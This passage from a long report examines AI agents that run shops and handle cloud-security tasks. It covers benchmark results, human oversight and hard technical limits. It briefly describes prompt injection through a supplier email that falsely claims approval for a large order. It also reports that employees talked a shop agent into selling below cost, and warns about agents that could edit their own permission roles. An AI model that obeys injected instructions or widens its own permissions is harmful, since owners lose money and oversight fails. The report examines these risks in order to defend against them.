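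The models' results also look better than they would in practice because Zhang and colleagues ran most of the models with several agent designs and reported only each model's best run. A shop owner would have to accept the result of whichever run they got.

Some failures were easy to understand. Before ordering stock or changing a price, an agent should check demand, stock, supplier conditions, reviews and news. GPT-5.5 checked everything important before 97% of these actions, while Grok 4.3 never did. Agents also tended to choose cheap suppliers, whose poor quality showed only later in returns and bad reviews. Customers returned 6.5% of what GPT-5.5 sold, compared with 2.0% for the hand-written policy.

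#### AutoVend

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models against a fairer baseline. In its simulation, built from the sales records of 99 real vending machines, one agent runs 20 machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Orders take about three days to reach the warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan.

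The opponent is a rule-based program that has access only to the information available to the agents. It forecasts demand from the previous 30 days, uses the critical fractile to set stock targets, subtracts open orders and restocks each machine weekly. Each model ran the business three times.

| Agent | Mean final assets (thousand yuan) | Variation between runs | Stock wasted | Average shelf space filled |
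|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 11% | 0.60% | 89% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | Not applicable | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 11% | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 20% | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11% | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 46% | 0.60% | 42% |

All 15 runs made money, whereas all seven reported runs in RetailBench lost money. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but RetailBench also charges much higher rent relative to the agent's starting money. Whether an agent survives depends heavily on such settings, so the comparison with the rule-based program is more informative. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs, while the other four models did worse than the program in all 12 of theirs.

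GPT-6.1 Sol finished with about 98,000 yuan more than the rule-based program, far more than the roughly $240 of computing per run that its reported efficiency implies. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a simple rule will beat every language model at running a small retail business. However, choosing the wrong model could still leave a firm with less than half of what the program would have earned.

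Low waste can be a sign of poor service. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted less stock than any other agent, but its machines were empty on a quarter of all machine-days.

Shi and colleagues also examined individual mistakes:

- Kimi K3 saw 4,701 units in the warehouse and planned 49 transfers to machines. All 49 failed because the warehouse didn't have enough of the particular products.
- In another run, Kimi K3 kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products. It bought 80 more units of one that hadn't sold for weeks, with 2,158 already in the warehouse.
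- DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid for a visit to a machine that had earned 5 yuan since the previous day, and added four items.
- GLM-5.3-Flash corrected four impossible transfers, then proposed the same four again five days later.

A program could catch the impossible transfers and the pointless reorder by comparing each request with the stock records. The repeated mistake is more worrying for a firm that expects its agent to learn from experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the start. The researchers caution that conditions also changed over time, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse.

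### A real shop

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, tested an agent with real goods and customers. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

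Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes some of the agent's instructions, including that it shouldn't order far more than the machine and inventory could hold, which was about 10 products per slot in the machine and about 30 of each product in the inventory. Such instructions alone can't stop a model from placing a larger order. The agent could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office's messaging system.

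Claudius lost money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their cost. None of the ordering simulations above would have exposed the agent's trouble refusing customers. This weakness also matters for purchasing, because a supplier's sales staff could use the same persuasion on an agent that negotiates with them.

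In the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, added a second machine in San Francisco, and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because the company also gave the agent new tools, including software for keeping customer records, and kept changing the system throughout. The Decoder notes that people could still manipulate the agent and it still made legal errors.

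Project Vend is good evidence that an agent can keep a tiny shop supplied, but the shop's customers were employees of the company that built the model, and some were trying to get a bargain. Customers at a normal shop would be less likely to test the software for fun, but also less likely to forgive its mistakes. The figures include no comparison of Claudius with a human shopkeeper or an ordinary reordering rule.

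### What the simulations leave out

InventoryBench and STOCKTAKE each use a single product. Baek and colleagues argue that firms can generally plan each product's stock separately, which is reasonable if the products don't compete for money or space. Products do compete in RetailBench and AutoVend, and several agents failed to keep track of them all. Even those tests are small compared with a retail chain. GPT-5.5 processed about 176,000 tokens (pieces of text) per simulated day to run one shop with 96 products. A chain with as many stores as Dollar General would need about 3.7 billion tokens a day at that rate, even if each store sold only 96 products.

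The simulations also give the agent accurate stock records. InventoryBench includes how much customers wanted when the shelf was empty, which real sales records don't. In a real shop, stock records can be wrong because staff miscount, goods break and thieves take things. Suppose the records in the earlier example show 150 units, but 40 have been stolen. The shop would still order 84 units, and its chance of meeting all demand would fall from 80% to about 44%. If the records show five units of a product but the shelf is empty, sales will drop to zero. An agent might conclude that customers have lost interest and never order the product again.

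Suppliers in these tests don't respond to the agent as real ones would. STOCKTAKE sets every disruption before the agent places its first order, and InventoryBench sets every delivery time in advance. This allows a fair comparison, since every agent faces the same events. But a real supplier could raise the price of air freight after noticing that an agent always pays for it when the port is busy. When goods are scarce, suppliers may also ration them by order size, which gives buyers a reason to order more than they need. Long and colleagues list rationing among the known causes of the ordinary bullwhip effect. The firms in their game react to one another, but all four agents run on the same model and aim to lower the chain's total cost, whereas a real supplier profits when a buyer orders too much.

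## What human oversight the agents receive and how well it works

Most of the simulations above ran with nobody to correct the agent. In real deployments, a security analyst or stock planner usually has some chance to step in. How much this helps depends on what the person sees, how early they see it and whether they can still stop the action.

### What the overseer sees and can undo

People have the most control when an agent must get approval before it acts, since the agent cannot apply a fix until an engineer accepts it or place an order until a planner does.

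Approvers also need enough information to justify refusing a change, which an engineer who sees only "Restrict role permissions: recommended" doesn't have. TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mondoo, proposes that a remediation agent show the weakness, every affected system, evidence that an attacker could exploit it on those systems, the exact commands it will run, any likely disruption and how to undo the change.

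When an agent acts within set limits, people see only the exceptions. In Google's example workflow, analysts receive the alerts that the triage agent judged with low or medium confidence. RELEX's customers typically review expensive orders, promotions and likely stockouts. When review comes after the action, staff see a record of what the agent has already done.

| Arrangement | Field | What the person sees | What the person can still do |
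|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Cloud security | A proposed fix, before anything changes | Refuse or edit it |
| Approval before action | Inventory | A proposed order, before it goes out | Change or delete it |
| Action within limits | Cloud security | Alerts the agent was unsure about | Decide those, and reopen closed ones |
| Action within limits | Inventory | Orders that break a rule or limit | Change those, and try to cancel the others |
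| Review after action | Cloud security | A list of accounts and machines already cut off | Restore access, but not the lost working time |
| Review after action | Inventory | Stock and sales reports, days or weeks later | Cancel unshipped orders and change the settings |

Google describes a move towards less direct human control. At its 2026 cloud conference, deSouza said the company had gone from human-led defence to a human in the loop, and then to "an AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans" (CRN, *5 Big Google Cloud Security And Wiz Announcements At Next 2026*, 2026). He expects a fleet of agents to do much of the routine work at machine speed, according to TechRadar's *An AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans*.

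Google Cloud describes its work for 2026 more modestly, saying it is currently focused on a "semi-autonomous" security centre that keeps people in the loop, with full autonomy as an eventual goal. Both descriptions could apply to the same customer, who might let the triage agent close alerts alone but require approval before anything disconnects a machine.

The head of security technology at the Spanish bank BBVA, a Google customer, says in Google Cloud's announcement that the agent filters out false positives and that its explanations help the team understand its recommendations. The explanation for an alert that the agent has closed is a safeguard only if someone opens the case and reads it.

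Security teams seem more cautious about repairs. Mondoo's co-founder reports in TechRadar that many limit remediation agents to recommendations or low-risk environments, while others add so much manual review that they lose the benefit of automation. The reason security chiefs give him most often is fear of what happens if something goes wrong. The article gives no figures, and Mondoo has a commercial interest, but the account is consistent with the products that only open a pull request by default.

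### What firms say about their oversight

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) asked security professionals how much autonomy AI had in their security operations centre. The survey covered 1,540 people in 14 countries, according to Intelligibberish's *77% of Security Teams Say They're Unprepared for AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

| Autonomy of AI in the security centre | All respondents | Chief information security officers | Threat analysts |
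|---|---|---|---|
| Can act independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| Can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| Only recommends | 13% | 5% | 27% |
| Plays no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 4% |

The analysts were about five times as likely as the security chiefs to say that AI only recommends actions. Darktrace suggests that the chiefs overestimate how advanced their tools are. Some analysts may also be unaware of what the software does on its own, like the team that mistook Defender's automatic containment for a spreading attack.

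The 14% is probably a poor estimate of how many teams let software act alone. Respondents had to choose one answer for their whole centre, even if it disables stolen accounts automatically but requires approval for everything else. Darktrace also sells software that responds to attacks automatically, so it benefits if readers think they should eventually stop requiring human approval.

Many teams have no agreed procedure for overseeing AI tools. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 practitioners used AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one. Without a defined workflow, each analyst has to decide how carefully to check the output.

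The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has published surveys that cover every kind of business agent, including customer-service and programming tools. In *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026), 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents, and 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments. The survey received 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing access rights, paid for it and helped write the questions. The Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that another 32% had a register but didn't update it in real time.

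Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports a second survey, from January 2026, which had 418 responses. It found that 82% had discovered, during the past year, at least one AI agent or workflow that security or IT didn't previously know about. The survey also found that 41% had made such a discovery more than once, which suggests that their registers were far from complete. The title of the Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) overstates the result, because a team that has discovered an agent now knows about it, and a "workflow" may be much simpler than an agent. Token Security, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

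In the same survey, 65% reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. In a third survey, which Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran for the security company Zenity and announced the same month, 47% did. The 18-percentage-point gap between two surveys from one organisation suggests that the result depends heavily on who responds and what counts as an incident. Neither figure measures how often security or purchasing agents go wrong.

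In the Token survey, the most common form of oversight was to let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and review higher-risk actions, which 53% of respondents did. Another 24% kept a person in the loop for most tasks, and 13% reported full autonomy. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38% required human approval, only 11% blocked the action automatically, and 24% required a log entry, which can help an investigator later but doesn't stop the action.

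These surveys barely cover stock planning. The closest result is from the Strata survey, in which the Alliance reports that 62% required human approval for financial transactions and 68% for system changes. A stock order is a financial transaction, but the IT and security staff who answered may have been thinking of bank payments.

### A classroom test of people and models

Baek and colleagues tested in a classroom whether a person improves an ordering agent's decisions. Their 69 participants played an inventory game based on the sales of three real products. Each participant tried three arrangements, one per product, in a random combination:

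- The participant saw the formula's recommended quantity and chose the order.
- The participant saw the formula's recommendation, the model's recommendation and the model's reasoning, and then chose the order.
- The model chose the orders, and every four periods the participant could send it written guidance.

Some participants didn't finish, so the researchers had 187 completed games instead of 207. They scored each game as they had in InventoryBench. For comparison, they ran the formula alone and the model with the formula, both without a person. They ran the model 100 times on each product because its orders vary from run to run.

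| Who chose the order | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Model that saw the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| The same model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |

The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand and found four statistically significant differences. People who saw advice from both the formula and the model did better than people who saw only the formula's advice, by about 0.07 after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and products. They beat the guided model by a similar amount, and also did better than the model working without a person. People who saw only the formula's advice did better than the formula alone.

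The model scored 0.464 with guidance and 0.482 without. The margins of error (0.018 and 0.007) overlap, so chance could explain the gap, and the researchers did not report a test of whether guidance made the model worse. Still, the result gives a firm no reason to expect that a monthly strategy meeting would improve a model that places orders on its own. Baek and colleagues caution that better models, or more frequent and structured guidance, might narrow or reverse the difference between having people guide the model and having them make the final decision.

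Participants helped most where the model had failed to account for something. One product's supplier sometimes lost orders, and the model didn't always detect this. Participants raised the later orders well above the model's recommendation. In summer they ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. They also tended to depart from its recommendations just after a jump in demand.

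The average score could rise only because weak players copied the model while strong players ignored it, so a higher average doesn't prove that people and the model improved each other's decisions. Baek and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest possible share of people who did better with the model's advice than either they or the model would have done alone. For example, if 70% of people would score 0.5 or less with the better of those two separate results, but only 30% do when they work with the model, then at least 40% must have moved above 0.5 because of the collaboration.

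For the three products, this minimum share was 30%, 36% and 60%. These estimates are rough, and the 30% could be anywhere from 12% to 58%. The average individual gain was clearly positive for only one product, and slightly negative for the product on which the model performed best when working alone. Many participants benefited, but the benefit was not reliable across products.

The experiment is encouraging because teams of people and AI often fail to beat the better of the two working alone. Baek and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that found this by combining many earlier experiments.

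The students were an imperfect substitute for planners because they knew nothing about the suppliers and the game didn't affect their grades. A planner who knows that a promotion starts on Friday should make better corrections. But the students managed one product at a time, while a planner may have hundreds of orders to review and no time to read the model's reasoning for each. So the experiment is better evidence for careful review of a few orders than for quick approval of many.

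### When planners should change a forecast

Studies of working planners also suggest that people should step in selectively. Fildes and colleagues (2009), whose work Baek and colleagues summarise, examined forecasts from four supply-chain companies and found that small adjustments to the software's forecasts tended to reduce accuracy, while large ones tended to improve it.

A likely reason is that planners make large changes when they have information the software lacks. In the earlier example, a planner who learns of the 100 lost units has good reason to raise the order from 84 to 184. But one who raises it to 90 because sales "feel strong" is probably reacting to an ordinary good week, which the forecast already accounts for.

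A company could ask planners to give a reason for every change and later compare the adjusted forecasts with actual sales. It shouldn't block all small changes, since the finding is an average and some small corrections are right. The finding also doesn't imply that planners should make their changes larger, and a planner with no new information would do best to leave the forecast alone.

### Too much trust in the agent

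An approver can also fail by changing too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) studies how language models rely on other software when checking code. It also reviews the research on people and describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving a fix that breaks a service. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as an attack the agent dismissed, because the software didn't flag it.

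The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface design and whether people must answer for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In a survey of security leaders by the security company Rapid7, 41% worried about over-reliance on AI.

Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people using a language model did better on routine tasks, such as spotting phishing emails, but sometimes followed the model's mistakes on harder ones, such as choosing defences against sophisticated attackers. A firm that sends only its hardest cases to people may therefore be relying on them where they are least able to challenge the agent.

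#### Analysts in a working security centre

Analysts don't always defer to an agent, though. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes how six experienced analysts at an American university used an agent on 108 alerts between late April and July 2026. The agent could only read data and draft a report, and the analysts decided what to file. They reused some or all of the agent's text for 91% of the alerts but kept its verdict for only 67%. In 34 cases they deleted the action it recommended, usually keeping most of the rest of the report.

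The analysts relied on local knowledge for some of these changes. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule, which detects a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set this up on their own devices, but the agent had no tool for finding this out.

Nobody independently checked the analysts' decisions, so the study can't show whether the analysts were right. They removed recommended actions but never added one, so they may have corrected an overcautious agent or become too ready to see alerts as harmless. They also deleted the agent's statements of uncertainty from 26 reports, so a supervisor reading one later would see a firm conclusion and have no reason to check it again.

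The analysts were reluctant to use the agent until its evidence became easy to check. In the first four weeks, the agent described its search results in words, and the analysts used it on only three of the recorded alerts. The researchers then made the agent attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Over the next nine weeks, the analysts used it on 105 alerts and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of those cases. The comparison is informal because there were so few cases before the change.

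This fits research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews. Explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reviewer can quickly confirm from a screenshot that the agent looked up an address and read the result correctly, but can't tell from it whether the agent should also have searched another machine.

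The Dropzone AI benchmark described earlier also suggests that the help an agent gives can outweigh the harm from misplaced trust in it. The benchmark involved 148 security professionals, according to Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't*. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* reports that in a simulated investigation of a Microsoft login system, participants with the agent were 85% accurate and those without it were 63% accurate. The vendor has an interest in the result, and people who are 85% accurate can still make serious mistakes.

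#### Mistakes that reviewers never see

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes an experiment to measure how an agent affects analysts' trust and diligence. The researchers asked 167 analysts to sort queues of 25 emails. One group saw the most suspicious emails first, along with the agent's verdicts and brief reasons. A second group received the emails in the same order but with no mention of AI, and a third received them in random order. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of the agent's advice from the effect of the order.

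The researchers deliberately included mistakes by the agent, because analysts would have had nothing to catch if it were always right. They set its recall, the share of malicious emails it identified, at 80%. This figure was not meant to represent the product's normal accuracy.

Analysts in the experiment checked every email, but the product closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst. At the experiment's error rate, it would close one in five malicious emails this way. Training analysts to be more sceptical would help only with the emails they receive.

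### Five hundred proposals a day

Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each. The reviews would take almost 17 hours, more than two people could do in eight-hour shifts with no breaks or other work. One person would have about 58 seconds per proposal to finish in a single shift.

Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey, found that the median organisation received about 100 alerts a day and that 27% received 500 or more. The median time for a thorough investigation was about 45 minutes. At that rate, investigating 500 alerts would take 375 hours, or a full day's work for 47 analysts. An approver who has two minutes for an alert can't repeat the investigation and has to rely mostly on the evidence the agent selected.

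Retailers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. If the retailer with a million stock levels sent only one in a thousand to a planner each day, the planner would have 1,000 reviews to do, which would take more than 33 hours.

In 1,000 minutes, reviewers could spend two minutes on each of 500 proposals or 20 minutes on each of 50. Suppose 20 of the 500 proposals are wrong, and a reviewer catches 30% of the errors in the proposals they check for two minutes and 90% in those they check for 20.

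| How reviewers spend 1,000 minutes | Wrong proposals they review | Wrong proposals they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes on all 500 | 20 | 6 |
| Twenty minutes on 50 chosen at random | 2 | 1.8 |
| Twenty minutes on 50 that include half the errors | 10 | 9 |

Careful review of 50 proposals catches more errors only if those 50 include more than a third of all errors, since 90% of a third is 30%. A random selection would include only a tenth. This calculation also treats every error as equally harmful. If the firm chooses the proposals with the largest blast radius, careful review may prevent more damage even when it catches fewer errors.

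### Fewer approvals or more

The strongest practical reason to require human approval for fewer actions is that people can't properly consider hundreds of decisions a day. The Cloud Security Alliance calls human approval a short-term safeguard that becomes a bottleneck as the number of agents grows. Without an unsupervised agent, some alerts may also never be investigated. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that two-thirds of security centres can't keep up with their alerts, and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. An agent could miss some attacks among those alerts and still find others that nobody would have looked for.

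Requiring fewer approvals also gives reviewers time to make each one more carefully. *Trusting the Tool* notes that people rely less on bad advice when they must decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. A planner could write down a quantity before opening the agent's proposal, then investigate if the two differ widely. This would be too slow for routine orders, such as milk, but reasonable for a $500,000 order.

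*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a team that removed approvals gradually. Analysts at first checked every suggestion from the team's assistant, CyberAlly, and later stepped in only when necessary. The team eventually automated phishing triage and the isolation of individual machines but kept people in charge of critical incidents. Removing approvals gradually lets a team see how well an agent performs before giving up control, provided that the team also checks the alerts the agent closed.

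The main argument against requiring fewer approvals is that someone has to choose correctly which actions still need review. If the agent chooses them by its own confidence, its confident mistakes will bypass the reviewer. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that in the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, including confident answers that were wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that limiting review to exceptions also does not help with unregistered agents, because no one has set the limits that would trigger a review.

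Small errors can add up even when no single error counts as an exception. If an ordering agent buys five units too many of each of 10,000 products, no single order looks unusual, but the firm ends up with 50,000 surplus units. A planner is more likely to find this pattern in a weekly report on total stock than by approving orders one at a time.

People who review only rare exceptions may also lose the skill to judge them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automation bias can weaken competence by discouraging people from reasoning and checking for themselves. A security team could have analysts investigate a few ordinary alerts from scratch each week, both to stay in practice and to check the agent's work independently.

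Human approval is more practical in inventory management than in cloud security because planners can review orders in batches, such as the day's 50 most consequential. A security team can't wait for a batch review during an attack, so it has to decide in advance which accounts and machines the software may cut off without approval.

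## Technical limits on what an agent can do

Reviewers can't study every action an agent proposes, so firms also use software to block some actions. A hard limit is a restriction that software outside the AI model enforces and the model can't override.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a hard limit

Suppose a shop's prompt tells its ordering agent never to order more than 150 units at once. The model reads this instruction along with the sales history and the supplier's emails, then writes an order. The instruction makes an order of 500 less likely but doesn't prevent one. If the purchasing system rejects every order above 150, it will block an order of 500 regardless of why the model wrote it.

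In the Beer Game tests by Long and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. Newer models probably do better, but a firm can't know how often they will fail in situations nobody has tested.

Outsiders can also insert their own instructions, an attack called prompt injection. A supplier's email might say that the buyer has approved 500 units, and the model may treat this as a real change to its instructions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence named Progent, which enforces fixed, detailed permissions on an agent's use of tools and blocked every attack in its tests. The survey also finds that stronger protection consistently requires more time and computing power.

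Some designs use other models to check the agent's work. *SHIELDS* (2026) describes an agent that repairs insecure operating-system settings while two other models assess its fixes, one for quality and one for possible disruption. A reviewing model can flag a problem that no rule covers, but it can make the same mistake as the first model, so its review isn't a hard limit.

### One request and the checks around it

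The machine in the earlier repair example runs a reporting program, but its access role lets it read and delete every customer file. An agent might ask the cloud provider to replace that role with one that only lets the machine read the program's folder.

The provider first checks the agent's identity. If the agent has its own account, the provider can reject requests from unknown software, and staff can trace the agent's actions or switch it off without locking anyone else out. An identity check can't detect when a genuine agent makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

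Many agents don't have their own account. If an engineer starts an agent while logged in as an administrator, the agent may inherit all her rights, and the logs will record its actions under her name. This is especially dangerous in the cloud, where one login may reach every database, machine and backup the company rents. A safer arrangement gives the agent a separate role and allows an action only if both the agent and the engineer have permission for it. The agent also must not be able to edit its own role, or it could remove the limit.

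An agent's access rights should be narrow and brief. In Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, advises companies to give agents short-lived, tightly scoped credentials. For example, an agent might get 15 minutes of access to change one role. It couldn't use that access to delete a database, and a thief who stole the credentials an hour later couldn't use them. The agent could still make a harmful change to that role within the 15 minutes.

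A policy check compares the exact action an agent requests with written rules, such as one that lets agents remove permissions but never add them. The check blocks forbidden actions no matter how convincing the agent's explanation is, but under this rule it would still let the agent remove a permission that a quarterly clean-up program needs. Neha Rungta of AWS recommends automated reasoning, which uses mathematical proofs to check that a system works correctly. A proof can show that no request will get past a rule, but it can't show that the rule is sensible.

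Next, the agent tries the change on a copy of the system. This should show whether the reports stop running, but not whether the change breaks a program missing from the copy.

The firm can then apply the change in stages. If 20 machines use the role, the firm can switch one to the new role, wait a day and then switch the others. A fault that appears within the day would affect only one machine, but a fault in the quarterly program would appear only after the others had switched.

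After each stage, the firm has to verify the result. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) warns that a successful reply from a cloud provider's interface doesn't show that the service has recovered. The survey recommends setting explicit success conditions and undoing the change if they aren't met. A condition such as "the morning report arrives by 8 a.m." would catch a late or missing report but not one that arrives with only half its data.

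### Testing a fix on a copy

Shahriar and colleagues describe a two-phase method for security repairs, in which an agent experiments on a replica of the target environment and then applies the verified steps to production. They attribute the method to Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*. That paper covers cloud management in general and proposes the method without testing it.

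In one example, an agent has to update all of a company's network gateways. It first creates a new gateway in a test account and tries several update plans there. It then turns what worked into a program of explicit rules, which conventional software can check before the agent runs it on the real gateways.

The paper's results come from a different experiment, in which four early agents managed virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each used a different interface, and all ran on models from the GPT-4 family. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

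| Interface | Creating machines | Changing machines | Monitoring machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Command line | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Infrastructure templates | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| Web portal | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Security repairs usually change existing systems, and no agent succeeded at more than 67% of the tasks that required such changes. One of the three changes required destroying and rebuilding a machine. Three of the four agents failed when they tried to save an image of the old machine. Running an agent in a test account would reveal this kind of failure without harming customers. The models are old and there were few tasks, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

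Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, measured what testing repairs on a copy can achieve. They ran a demonstration social network on a small cluster and caused five kinds of fault, 100 times each. A language model proposed repairs, and their system, GuardedAct, tried each one on a simplified copy of the network that replayed recent activity. GuardedAct estimated the damage to other services, then either ran the repair or sent it to a person.

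| Method | Faults repaired within five minutes | Healthy services damaged | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model limited to five kinds of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

The simulation added about eight seconds per action. More than half of the reduction in damage came from limiting the model to five kinds of action, such as restarting a service or restoring an earlier configuration. That limit needs no simulation, so it is a good first step for a firm.

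GuardedAct decides whether to act alone by calculating

confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B* is the predicted damage, weighted by each affected service's traffic. *B*max is the largest *B* among the candidate repairs for the same incident. *r* measures how easily someone could reverse the action, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for restoring a configuration. GuardedAct runs the repair if the result is at least 0.6.

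A restart with half the maximum predicted damage scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so it goes to a person. Restoring a configuration scores 1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.90 even at the maximum predicted damage. The formula therefore approves every configuration restore, including one that takes down the whole site in the simulation. A firm using this method should also set an absolute limit on *B*.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a repair aimed at the wrong service can look safe in the simulation and run automatically. The damage estimate also depends on a complete map of the dependencies between services, and such maps quickly go out of date in a fast-changing system.

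### What undo can restore

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that can take only reversible actions on its own, such as ending a login session. A person must authorise permanent ones, such as wiping data. The agent must write a script to undo each action it proposes. A simulation also checks whether the action would cause a disaster, such as disconnecting the network's only DNS server, which computers need to find one another by name.

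| Action | How to reverse it | What reversal doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling an account | Enable it again | Lost working time |
| Replacing an access role | Restore the saved version | Work that failed in the meantime |
| Deleting backups | Impossible without another copy | The data, if the original is lost too |
| Ordering goods that haven't shipped | Cancel, if the supplier agrees | Any cancellation fee |
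| Ordering goods that have shipped | Negotiate a return | Freight costs and any discount given to the supplier |

The ability to undo changes is common in ordinary software but much rarer in research on agents. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) notes that file systems, databases and the tools that release new software can all return to earlier versions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll back, and even fewer could reverse effects outside the agent's own system, such as a payment.

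Restoring the agent's workspace doesn't reverse those outside effects. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that can return an agent's files and programs to an earlier state within milliseconds, but any change the agent made to a remote database remains. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) argues that the software around an agent must have a way to undo every request it permits. If the agent rents a machine and then fails a later check, for example, the software has to send the cloud provider a request to shut the machine down. Some actions, such as deleting the last backup, can't be undone this way.

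Another approach is to delay an agent's irreversible actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds these actions back until it has validated the whole task. An agent moving a database could create the new one and copy the data, but the software would delete the old one only after checking the copy. Delaying actions is harder when the next step depends on an outsider's response. For example, an agent can't learn whether a supplier accepts an order without sending it.

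Firms can also replace permanent actions with reversible ones. An agent can disable an unused firewall rule instead of deleting it, or the purchasing system can keep each order as a draft for an hour before sending it.

### Limits on orders

Purchasing systems can enforce similar limits on an ordering agent. Each stops some errors and misses others.

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
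| Cap on each order | One order for 1,500 units instead of 150 | Ten orders for 150 |
| Monthly budget | Too much total spending | Spending the whole budget on the wrong product |
| Approved suppliers | Orders to invented or fraudulent sellers | Too large an order to a genuine seller |
| Hold on unusual orders | Orders far from a product's normal quantity, until a person decides | Small errors across thousands of products |

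What a limit applies to can matter more than how strict it is. In the earlier example of an agent that left out in-transit stock, capping each order at 133 units left the shop with 215 units after eight weeks, compared with 34 for a correct agent. Suppose the purchasing system instead refused any order that would bring stock on hand plus in-transit stock above 500 units. The same agent could order 150 units in the first week and 100 in each later week, leaving 100 units after eight weeks. The system would have to count in-transit stock from its own records, since the agent's figures would contain the error.

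### What reduced costs in the Beer Game

Long and colleagues tested a budget cap in a 20-week version of the Beer Game. They gave each agent a fixed amount to spend, and the game rejected orders that the agent couldn't pay for. In a separate test, they told all four agents what customers had bought that week.

| Model | Mean cost, no changes | With budget cap | With demand data | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
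| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 (−25%) | 1,765 (−18%) | 1,596 (−25%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 (−39%) | 4,383 (−38%) | Not reported |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 (−41%) | 1,559 (−25%) | 1,063 (−49%) |

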